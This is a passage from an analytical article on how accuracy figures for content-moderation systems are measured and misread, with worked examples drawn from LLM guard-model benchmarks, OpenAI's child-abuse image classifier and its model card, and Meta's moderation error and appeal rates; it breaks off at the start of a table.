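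Ovalle and colleagues tried to remove items whose labels conflict with the Iris policy from four public sets of requests and six of assistant answers. They had two general-purpose language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judge every item by that policy, and removed an item when both models disagreed with its label. This removed 16.0% of the requests and 16.2% of the answers. Almost nine in ten of the removed items were labeled "harmful", so the public sets generally forbid more than the Iris policy does. HarmBench lost 42% of its requests, and OpenAI Moderation lost about 10%.

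Scores jumped, and the order of the models changed.

| Model | Mean F1 on requests, original labels | Mean F1 on requests, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | 81.9% | 87.4% |
| Iris Content Guard | 81.6% | 94.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters, fell from first to fifth. The filter favours its two judges, DeepSeek and GLM, because it drops exactly the items both would get wrong, which is why Ovalle and colleagues publish the unfiltered scores. But Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in the filtering, gained about as much as the judges did, so the policy mismatch probably accounts for most of the rise.

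After filtering, many models scored above 95% on several of the sets, and Ovalle and colleagues conclude that the public benchmarks are approaching saturation. These scores are weak support for that conclusion because they come mostly from two sets. All seven models scored above 95% on HarmBench's requests, where a model that flagged everything would score 100%. Four did so on XSTestHarm, which has only 72 harmful answers among 435 after filtering. Their scores of 96.0%, 96.5%, 97.2% and 97.9% correspond to about six, five, four and three mistakes. On OpenAI Moderation, no model scored above 90%.

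The table is better evidence. Four very different models average between 93.5% and 94.2%, so the sets are of little use for picking the best one. On the makers' own harder test, F1 on requests ranged from 64.0% to 88.8%. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that a classifier with 395 million parameters matched guard models several times its size on the standard public sets, and that training a model to reason before its verdict did not raise its score (81.35% with reasoning, 81.42% without). Na concludes that the sets may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores, or that reasoning may not help with this task.

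Guard models can still perform poorly in other languages, even though scores on English test sets are near saturation. On its makers' own multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages.

### Equal F1, unequal filters

The harder test, Iris Safety Evaluations, has 3,195 requests graded as clearly harmless, borderline but harmless, borderline but harmful, or clearly harmful. The first two grades count as safe and the last two as harmful. Iris Content Guard has an F1 of 88.8% on these requests, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 88.5%.

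An operator with a limited number of reviewers cares about recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead. A tester sets each model's threshold as low as possible while flagging at most, say, 5% of the safe items, and then measures the share of harmful items flagged. At 5%, Iris Content Guard catches 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek catches 46.6%.

| Model | F1 | Safe requests flagged by default | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% | Partial AUC |
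|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 0.728 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% | 0.479 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% | 0.476 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% | 0.598 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% | 0.549 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard scores 12 points lower than DeepSeek on F1 but almost 20 points higher on recall at the 5% limit. The test has 1,479 harmful requests, so each recall has a standard error of about one point, and these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

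A threshold can separate harmful requests from harmless ones only if the filter scores them differently. Suppose a filter gives 0.97 to a request for help making a nerve agent and 0.62 to a novelist's question about one. A threshold of 0.8 flags the first but not the second. If the filter gave both requests 0.999, any threshold that let the novelist's question through would also let the other request through.

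Models that write their verdicts tend to produce scores bunched near 0 and 1. Ovalle and colleagues calculated each such model's score from the probabilities it gave to the words for "violating" and "safe" when it wrote the verdict. A reasoning model has usually reached a conclusion by then, so it gives one word nearly all the probability. Iris Content Guard was trained to output graded scores directly.

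Among the requests DeepSeek flags, its scores are no better than chance at telling real violations from false alarms. By default, it flags 148 of the 1,716 safe requests and catches about 1,290 of the harmful ones. The 5% limit allows at most 85 false flags, and raising the threshold to meet it leaves DeepSeek with 689 harmful requests caught. Discarding flagged requests at random until 85 safe ones were left would have kept about 740 harmful ones.

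Bunched scores do no harm if the items within the bunch are in the right order. As Na points out, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how a model ranks the items, so stretching the scores over a wider range can't improve it. Hu tried temperature scaling, a standard way to rescale scores, on general-purpose models. It cut the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, to between about a third and a sixth of its former size, but left the order of the items unchanged. When scores are bunched, however, differences such as that between 0.9991 and 0.9994 are mostly noise, or vanish in rounding and leave ties.

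In a second case, Na compares the small classifier with GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning. Both were trained on the same 127,465 conversations, and the classifier has an average F1 score of 82.9% and GuardReasoner 82.05%. With false positives limited to 1%, the classifier catches 44.8% of the harmful items and GuardReasoner catches 10.1%. Na built the small classifier and Reflection built Iris, so both cases come from people with a product to recommend. Na also cites a 2025 paper by Chegini and colleagues. According to its title, reasoning improves accuracy but can hurt recall at critical operating points.

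Reducing reasoning effort helped some models and hurt others. When Ovalle and colleagues halved DeepSeek's reasoning effort, its recall at 5% rose from 46.6% to 55.1%, and Qwen3.8-27B also did better with less reasoning. GLM did worse with less, and its recall fell from 51.2% to 41.2%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also did worse, although its two runs used different software and aren't strictly comparable.

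When the limit on false flags is 10% instead of 5%, DeepSeek's recall is 87.3% and its gap to Iris Content Guard shrinks from 32 points to 1.3. DeepSeek's own verdicts flag 8.6% of safe requests, so it can keep all of its flags under a 10% limit. An operator who can accept that many false flags loses little recall by choosing DeepSeek, but pays about five times as much per item to run it.

Partial AUC makes a comparison less dependent on a single false-positive limit. It is the area under the ROC curve over a range of low false-positive rates, here 0 to 10%, divided by the largest possible area in that range, which equals the average recall over the range. A filter with a recall of 40% at every false-positive rate below 5% and 90% from there to 10% has a partial AUC of 0.65, while a random ranking gets 0.05. The ordinary AUC covers all false-positive rates, so nine-tenths of its range lies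 above 10%, where few operators would set a threshold. On requests, Iris Content Guard's partial AUC is 0.728 and DeepSeek's is 0.479, a large gap overall, though it nearly closes at the upper end of the range.

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, and that the test's error rates hold. At the 5% false-positive limit, both filters send reviewers about 4,950 safe requests. Iris Content Guard also sends them 786 harmful ones and DeepSeek 466, a difference of 320, although the filters' F1 scores differ by 0.3 points. Real traffic would probably contain fewer borderline requests than the test does, so both filters might flag fewer safe ones. Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

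Iris Content Guard's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because Reflection wrote the policy, built the test and trained the model. Iris learned the policy from about 167,000 training records, while most of its rivals read it in a prompt and Qwen3Guard couldn't use it at all. Panels of language models labelled both the training records and the test's answers, though Reflection used different models for each. The training panel matched the majority of three human raters on 88% of requests and 83% of answers. On the public sets with their original labels, Shieldstral had a higher average than Iris on both requests and answers.

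But that home advantage can't easily explain the contrast with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's F1 shows that it applied the policy about as well as Iris did when it could answer yes or no. It fell behind only when the limit required it to rank the requests it had flagged. Ovalle and colleagues set each threshold on the same items they used for scoring, which can inflate a model's results, so they repeated the comparison with thresholds set on separate items. No model's recall changed by more than 1.2 points.

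A guard model can also rank content well and still have a low F1. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models on six public sets, calculating average precision from each model's ranking and F1 from its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. The largest Qwen3Guard had the highest average precision over the six sets, 94.1%, but came fourth by F1. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the smallest ShieldGemma had an average precision of 91% but an F1 of only 26%, because most harmful answers were near the top of its ranking but few scored above 0.5. An operator could recover much of that lost F1 by lowering the threshold. Changing the threshold would not help DeepSeek at the 5% limit, because its scores lack the information needed to separate the requests it flags.

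## OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier: small error rates and human review

A classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needs a far lower false-positive rate than the 5% limit that suits some guard models. Abusive images are extremely rare among ordinary uploads, and a trained person has to check a flagged image before the service reports anyone. At a 5% rate, a service that receives 10 million images would send about half a million harmless ones to its reviewers.

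OpenAI released its child-abuse image classifier on 16 November 2026 and offers it free to organisations that pass vetting. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it works and where it is weak.

### Known images and new ones

OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, describes a separate method that platforms use to find known abuse images. Software computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with fingerprints of images that experts have already confirmed as abuse. The comparison still works if the file has been resized or compressed. According to *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), the dominant tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009.

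A newly made image has no fingerprint on any list, so a platform needs a classifier that analyzes the picture itself to find it. New images matter most because they are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, lists sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and AI image generators among the sources of new material.

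François and colleagues describe two ways to build a classifier for child-abuse images. A developer can train it on confirmed abuse images, which few people may legally hold, or combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The combination avoids the legal problem but misses abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. OpenAI trained its classifier on confirmed images, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of such material.

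OpenAI said in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it ran both fingerprint matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, on uploads. Its experts looked at content only after a classifier had flagged it. They reported confirmed cases to NCMEC, which reviews the reports and sends them to the police, according to OpenAI's child-safety figures for the first half of 2025. A false flag that gets past the reviewer can therefore lead the police to investigate an innocent person. If the tools miss an abusive image, the reviewers never see it.

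### Half the flags for the same finds

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool, which may be Thorn's classifier, on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

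The second result follows from the first. If one tool flags 52% as many images as the other but catches the same number of abusive ones, the abusive share of its flags is 1/0.52, or 1.9, times as high. These results don't establish either tool's precision, because a rise from 2% to 4% would fit them as well as a rise from 40% to 77%.

A hypothetical example shows how such a gain affects the usual scores. A service receives 10 million images, 100 of them abusive. The old and new classifiers each catch 80 of the 100, but the old one flags 800 images in total and the new one flags 416.

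| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless images flagged | 720 | 336 |
| Precision | 10.0% | 19.2% |
| False-positive rate | 0.0072% | 0.0034% |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy | 99.9926% | 99.9964% |
| AUC | 0.99797 | 0.99799 |

With the new tool, reviewers open about five images for each abusive one they find, down from ten. Accuracy rises by less than 0.004 percentage points, because the tool avoids 384 mistakes in 10 million images.

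Relative error reduction is often a better way to report gains near the top of the scale, but it also fails here. The new tool makes 52% fewer mistakes than the old one, but a program that flags nothing would make only 100 mistakes, 86% fewer than the old one. When abuse is this rare, any measure that counts a missed abuse image and an unnecessary review equally will favour flagging nothing. Precision avoids this problem so long as the two tools have the same recall.

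The AUC figures in the table assume that each of the 20 abusive images missed by both tools ranks below 100,000 harmless images, or 1% of the total, under either tool. They also assume that each of the 80 caught images ranks below half of the falsely flagged ones, which is 360 for the old tool and 168 for the new. The missed images then account for about 99% of all the misordered pairs, and the new tool does not rank them any higher.

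AUC would rise by the same amount if the new tool only moved each missed image from about 100,000th place to 99,200th. Reviewers would not see the difference, because they stop after a few hundred images. With only 100 abusive images, the AUC also has a standard error of about 0.003, roughly 200 times the gain. Testing both tools on the same images would reduce that uncertainty, but hardly by enough to detect the gain.

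Recall at a fixed false-positive rate separated the guard models, but it separates these two tools only if the tester sets the rate low enough. At a limit of 0.0034%, the new tool catches 80 of the 100 images, while the old one would need a higher threshold and would miss some images it now catches. At 1%, both tools would catch nearly every abusive image that they rank sensibly, and the operator would have 100,000 harmless images to review.

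The service can instead use the improvement to find more abuse images. If its reviewers can handle 800 images, it can lower the new tool's threshold until the tool flags 800 again, which may catch some of the 20 missed images among the extra 384. Catching even four more would be worthwhile, though only about one in a hundred of the extra flags would be right. The choice between reducing reviewers' work and finding more children depends on the service's staff and priorities.

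Reviewers save time when the classifier flags fewer harmless images, but they still have to look at the same 80 abusive ones, which is the worst part of the job.

### Test collections and live uploads

At a rate of one abusive image in 100,000 uploads, a random sample of 30,000 would contain 0.3 abusive images on average, too few to measure recall the way the Twitter researchers did for hate speech. Recall has to be measured on a collection of confirmed images, and NCMEC gave OpenAI access to restricted material from past cases for both training and testing.

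Such a collection is of little use for judging precision, just as balanced tests were for the hate-speech detectors. Both hypothetical tools would have a precision above 99.9% on equal numbers of abusive and harmless images.

OpenAI's card has separate sections on offline evaluation, which uses stored test images, and online evaluation, which uses live uploads. According to ROOST, the card explains why precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on the stored images. It reports results separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and says OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

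When reviewers compare two tools on live uploads, they can count the abusive images each tool flagged but not the ones both missed. If the tools find about the same number, their recall is about the same, but it could be 80% or 20%. Some of the images they find may also differ. If two hypothetical tools each caught 80 abusive images and 70 of those were the same, using both would catch 90.

The 48% figure also depends on the traffic on which OpenAI measured it. In the table below, the invented tools keep the same error rates, and only how common abuse is changes.

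| Abusive images per 10 million | Flags, old tool | Flags, new tool | Reduction | Precision, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 728 | 344 | 53% | 2% |
| 100 | 800 | 416 | 48% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1,520 | 1,136 | 25% | 70% |

Where abuse is more common, a larger share of the flags is correct under either tool, so a smaller share of reviewers' work is wasted. The new tool spares reviewers 384 harmless images in each row. A service deciding how many reviewers to hire therefore needs the error rates and an estimate of its own prevalence, and can't rely on the percentage saved on another service's uploads. Its harmless images will also be different. A service that allows adult pornography will probably get more false flags than one used mainly for holiday pictures.

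Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one figure from each.

- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

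These numbers measure different things. The first is precision among the images the classifier scored highest, where precision should be best, and it excludes everything scored lower. The second is a rate of punishment, which depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. The third is recall on one kind of image. The gap between 72% and 25% doesn't show that the classifier works worse at invideo AI, since the same tool can have a precision of 2% or 70% depending on where it is used. The figures are also given without the number of cases behind them. If fal's reviewers had checked only 50 flags, the 72% would have a standard error of about 6 points.

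### Whose abuse the classifier misses

The card breaks recall down by the estimated age, race and sex of the children. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

The classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and between 9.7% and 15.5% of those tagged as other groups, so it missed images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the group was very small. With only 100 such images in the test, the 38.7% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the smallest gap with another group is 23 points.

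A single recall figure would have hidden this gap between groups. In an invented test of 1,000 abusive images, the classifier catches 61 of the 100 tagged as Black (61%) and 792 of the other 900 (88%). Its overall recall is 85.3%, which is within the range for the other groups.

An overall score can also rise while the gap widens. If a new version caught nine more images from the large group and five fewer from the small one, overall recall would improve by 0.4 points, and a developer choosing by that number would ship it. Likewise, in the comparison on live uploads, two tools may find the same number of abusive images but different children, and the total of 80 in the worked example would not reflect the difference.

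Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that images of Black children are more likely to go undetected, provided the test set resembles the abuse images that circulate. The racial tags are American social categories, which describe skin tone and features only roughly. The cause is also unclear. The training data may have included too few images of Black children, or those in the test may have been harder to classify for another reason, such as being darker or showing younger children. According to ROOST, the card also reports weaker results for the youngest children.

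Lowering the threshold for every image would raise recall for all groups but also produce more false flags, and it would not necessarily close the gap. More and better training images might close it, but OpenAI depends on outside organisations for those, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat the gap as a problem for the whole field as well as for the company. They expect OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement.

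### One card and nothing to set beside it

Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless welcome the card as real progress for child safety. They mainly praise its openness, particularly its detail on how precision trades off against recall. They are well placed to judge, and one of them, Margaret Mitchell, helped invent model cards in 2019. But another, Camille François, is not disinterested, because she is the founding president of ROOST, which built the new classifier into its free review software, Coop, in time for the launch.

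ROOST calls OpenAI's model card the first for any classifier of this kind. François and colleagues counted fewer than five classifiers for detecting new abuse images on sale in April 2026. Thorn's and Google's made up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms named in public documents, and neither had a model card. Buyers typically couldn't find out whether a product was trained on real abuse images or combined nudity detection with age estimates, how well it handled AI-generated images, or whether it worked equally well for all children.

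It is therefore impossible to say whether 61.3% is low for the field. A rival might catch 85% of the same images or 50%. Rodriguez and colleagues think similar gaps probably exist elsewhere, because researchers have found them in other text and image filters. That guess is reasonable, but it doesn't replace a measurement. For now, critics can only hold to account the company that published its weakness, which gives its competitors a good reason not to publish theirs. François and colleagues had predicted this problem seven months earlier and called it a tragedy of first movers.

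François and colleagues write that safety teams without error rates set thresholds wrongly and misjudge how many reviewers they need, and that organisations routinely give up on the tools. A team that knows which kinds of images its classifier often gets wrong can send more of them to human reviewers.

One objection to publishing is that abusers will learn which images get through. François and colleagues reply with the computer-security principle that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, because attackers find the flaws anyway. But a software company can often fix a published flaw within days, whereas a classifier's weak spot may last until someone collects new training images that almost nobody may lawfully possess. Still, a recall figure for a racial group is very useful to a platform and gives an abuser little help, so a card can include it and leave out details that would help someone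 evade detection.

The second objection is that there is no common test. Outsiders can't build one, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a set of verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back scores for each type of image and group of children, without seeing the images. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests in its card, and ROOST has started its own research into the accuracy of these tools.

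Testing on a closed server would show which tool catches more abuse images, and for which children. Showing which one wastes less of the reviewers' time would also require a very large collection of ordinary images. The two hypothetical tools differ by 384 false flags per 10 million harmless images, so on 100,000 images one would wrongly flag about seven and the other about three, too few to tell them apart with any confidence. On a million, the expected counts would be 72 and 34, which is enough.

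## Meta: what an error rate means on a large platform

People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, so an error rate that looks negligible can affect millions of them. From July to September 2025, Meta removed less than 1% of new content, and less than 0.1% by mistake, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total.

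Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Dividing the number of mistaken removals by the share of removals that were mistaken suggests that Meta removed at least 365 million posts on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram. These totals are rough, partly because Meta's precision figure leaves out some kinds of removal.

What a change of 0.1 percentage points means depends on whether the mistakes are a share of removed posts or of all posts.

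| Mistakes as a share of | Posts in the quarter | Mistakes | Effect of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | About 490 million | About 11% | 490,000 posts |
| All posts | At least 200 billion | 0.03% or less | At least 200 million posts |

A precision gain of 0.1 points would prevent about 490,000 mistaken removals a quarter, or 5,300 a day. But 0.1% of all posts is almost four times the number Meta removed by mistake, so mistakes could more than triple and Meta could still truthfully say they were less than 0.1% of content.

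An overall error rate also mostly reflects spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Meta therefore estimates precision for each policy, multiplies each policy's error rate by its number of removals, and adds up the results.

The best public breakdown, from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), covers the European Union from January to June 2025. Meta published the report under the EU law that requires large platforms to disclose how they moderate content. The figures below cover ordinary posts, not ads or Marketplace listings.

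| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Complaints | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
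| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |

The shares are approximate because some of the complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier months. Machines removed nearly all the spam, while people made most of the decisions about threats and bullying, which depend more on context.

### What Meta measures

Meta's best-known measure is the prevalence of violating content, which it calculates as a share of views rather than of posts. One violating post with a million views counts as much as a million violating posts with one view each. Because prevalence measures the violating content people still see after Meta's removals, it depends on what people post and what Meta's feeds promote as well as on how much Meta finds. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in late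 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributes to real-world events.

In the same report, Meta credits large language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The models may have caused the drop, but Meta has also changed how it measures prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. In the quarter before Facebook's improvement, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. A change in labelling can therefore move measured prevalence by as much as the gain Meta credits to its models.

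To measure precision, Meta samples posts it has acted on and has people label each one as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. The metric covers the work of both automated systems and human reviewers, but it doesn't count violating posts that Meta left up.

Another measure, the proactive rate, is easy to mistake for recall. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. Suppose Meta removes 95 hateful posts it found itself and five more that users reported, but misses another 900. Its proactive rate is 95%, but its recall is 10%.

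Appeals reveal mistakes only on posts whose authors complain, so the figures exclude people who don't appeal, either because they don't know they can or because they expect to lose.

None of these measures is a benchmark accuracy, because each covers a different part of Meta's traffic, and that traffic changes every day.

### The record of mistakes

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) revisits internal Meta documents from 2020 that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. According to press reports of the leak, the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

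That wording leaves out what the 77% is a share of. The figure almost certainly means that 77% of the Arabic posts the systems removed as terrorist content were harmless, which is a precision of 23%. If the systems had deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts, Facebook would hardly have functioned in Arabic.

Overall precision can easily hide such a failure. Suppose a million of the 490 million removals in a quarter came from this system. Raising its precision from 23% to 90% would save 670,000 posts from wrongful removal, many of them perhaps news reports or political comment, but would raise overall precision by only 0.14 points. Fixing a small fault in spam detection could produce the same gain.

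In January 2025, Meta announced that one or two of every ten posts it had removed the previous month may have been mistakes. It required its systems to be more confident before removing a post, and began relying on user reports to find less severe violations instead of searching for them automatically. It also ended its US fact-checking programme. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* describes the changes as Meta's most significant since the aftermath of the 2016 election.

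Meta halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 and had cut them by more than 75% by the second, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) also records a fall in appeals and restorations, which fits the claim that mistakes fell.

A platform can make fewer mistakes by making better decisions or by removing fewer posts. Suppose it removes 100 posts, 15 of them by mistake, and then cuts its mistakes by 75%, to about four. If it still correctly removes the other 85, its precision rises to 96%. If its precision rises only to 90%, which was Meta's worldwide figure later that year, it removes about 38 posts, 34 of which violate the rules. Meta has not published a precision figure for the United States that would show which case is closer to the truth.

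There is some evidence that enforcement fell. Social Media Today, a trade publication, reported that after the change Meta took action against far less bullying and harassment, and found a smaller share of bullying before users reported it. People may also have posted less abuse, but a higher threshold would be expected to produce both results.

At the end of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of mistaken removals for what Meta called a very brief period. Based on the previous quarter's average, one day of the bug would add over 570,000 mistakes, more than a 0.1-point gain in precision would prevent in three months.

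By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. At the number of removals Meta made in the third quarter of 2025, that improvement would mean about 10 million fewer mistakes a quarter, mostly on Instagram. The real improvement may be smaller, because the earlier figures were "more than" 90% for Facebook and "more than" 87% for Instagram.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

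In December 2025 Meta announced that it would move content review to large language models over the next few years. The following March, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) described early tests. On adult sexual solicitation, the new systems found twice as much violating content as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta did not publish error rates by language for the tests, so the published results don't show how accuracy varies across those languages.

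The company also planned to use fewer outside contractors, such as the moderators it pays through Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta planned for AI to do more than 90% of the review for some kinds of content by the end of the year, with expected savings of billions of dollars annually, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputed the emphasis on cost and pointed to quality.

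Meta's main evidence is a comparison with human reviewers. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), the company claimed that its systems make on average "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations.

The 13% is a share of the mistakes human reviewers make, and Meta has not published how many they make. If reviewers are wrong about 10% of the posts they remove, a 13% reduction brings that to 8.7%. If they are wrong about 2%, the same reduction brings that to 1.7%.

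It's also unclear what counts as a mistake. Suppose human reviewers receive a batch with 150 violating posts. They remove 100 posts, 90 of them correctly, and miss the other 60 violations. A model that finds 10% more violations would correctly remove 99 posts. The number it wrongly removes depends on whether the 13% drop in mistakes covers only wrongful removals or missed violations too.

| | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Precision |
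|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 90 | 10 | 90.0% |
| Model, if 13% fewer wrong removals | 99 | 8.7 | 91.9% |
| Model, if the share of removals that are wrong falls by 13% | 99 | 9.4 | 91.3% |
| Model, if wrong removals and misses together fall by 13% | 99 | 9.9 | 90.9% |

If missed violations count as mistakes, the model wrongly removes almost as many posts as human reviewers do, and nearly all of the improvement comes from finding more violations. That would still be useful, but it would not help people whose posts Meta wrongly removes.

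Meta hasn't disclosed how many posts were in the test, how it chose them, or the results for each policy and language. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it consistently outperforms current methods. Experienced reviewers are a sensible standard, but they can misread a policy in the same way as everyone else at the company. The models also learned from human reviewers' past decisions, according to the Financial Times, so they may repeat the reviewers' consistent errors, as models trained on ImageNet's labels did.

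In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. Some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta rejected the criticism and cited its 13% figure.

Both sides could be right. Suppose 90% of human reviewers' mistakes are on English posts and 10% are on posts in other languages. If the model makes 15% fewer mistakes than the reviewers in English and 5% more in the other languages, it makes 13% fewer overall. The employees' accounts are not measurements, and some employees may fear for their jobs, but an overall average can hide the kind of failure they describe.

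The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, asked the company to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw potential for fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Test results for each language, published alongside the human error rate for that language, would confirm or refute most of the employees' charges.

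### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. For the first half of 2025, Meta reported its automation overturn rate, the percentage of automatic actions it later reversed. It counted reversals made up to one month after the period ended.

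Facebook and Instagram together had an overturn rate of 4.1%. For posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English, 20.6% in Spanish and 23.1% in Italian. The combined rate is lower than the rate for any single language, perhaps because it includes other kinds of action and content with no identifiable language.

The rate in Italian is almost four times that in Slovenian, but the systems don't necessarily make four times as many mistakes in Italian. Italian users may complain more often, or Meta's second reviewers may be more willing to reverse decisions in Italian. Meta calls the rate only a rough guide, because not every restoration corrects an error and not every error leads to a restoration.

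A high overturn rate can still show that there are many mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta staff, shows how to use reversed removals as a lower limit on mistakes. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, there are at least as many mistakes as reversals. This holds however few users appeal, though fewer appeals make the limit looser.

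They allow for reversals that don't correct a mistake, such as goodwill restorations or those prompted by new evidence from the user. In their example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 of a million, or 4.7%. It has kept its promise only if at least 36.2% of the reversals (1 − 3/4.7) did not correct a mistake.

By the same calculation, more than 56% of the Italian reversals would have to have been made for reasons other than correcting a mistake to bring the share of mistakes down from 23.1% to 10%, about the share Meta later reported worldwide. That seems unlikely, so Meta's automatic removals of Italian posts were probably much less precise than its removals worldwide, although the two figures cover different periods.

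Agarwal and colleagues require each reversal to correspond to a removal in the group under study. The overturn rate meets this condition, but Facebook's complaints table does not, because some restorations concern earlier removals. The method also can't show that Meta missed a target, since the DSA doesn't require platforms to set one in advance. Nor does the DSA define "accuracy", so a platform may calculate it from complaints, and complaints then can't be used to verify it.

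The European Commission introduced standard templates for the second half of 2025, which require accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. If a platform's three numbers come from the same set of items, they also determine what share of those items violated the rules:

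share violating = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of the table gives the result, allowing for rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
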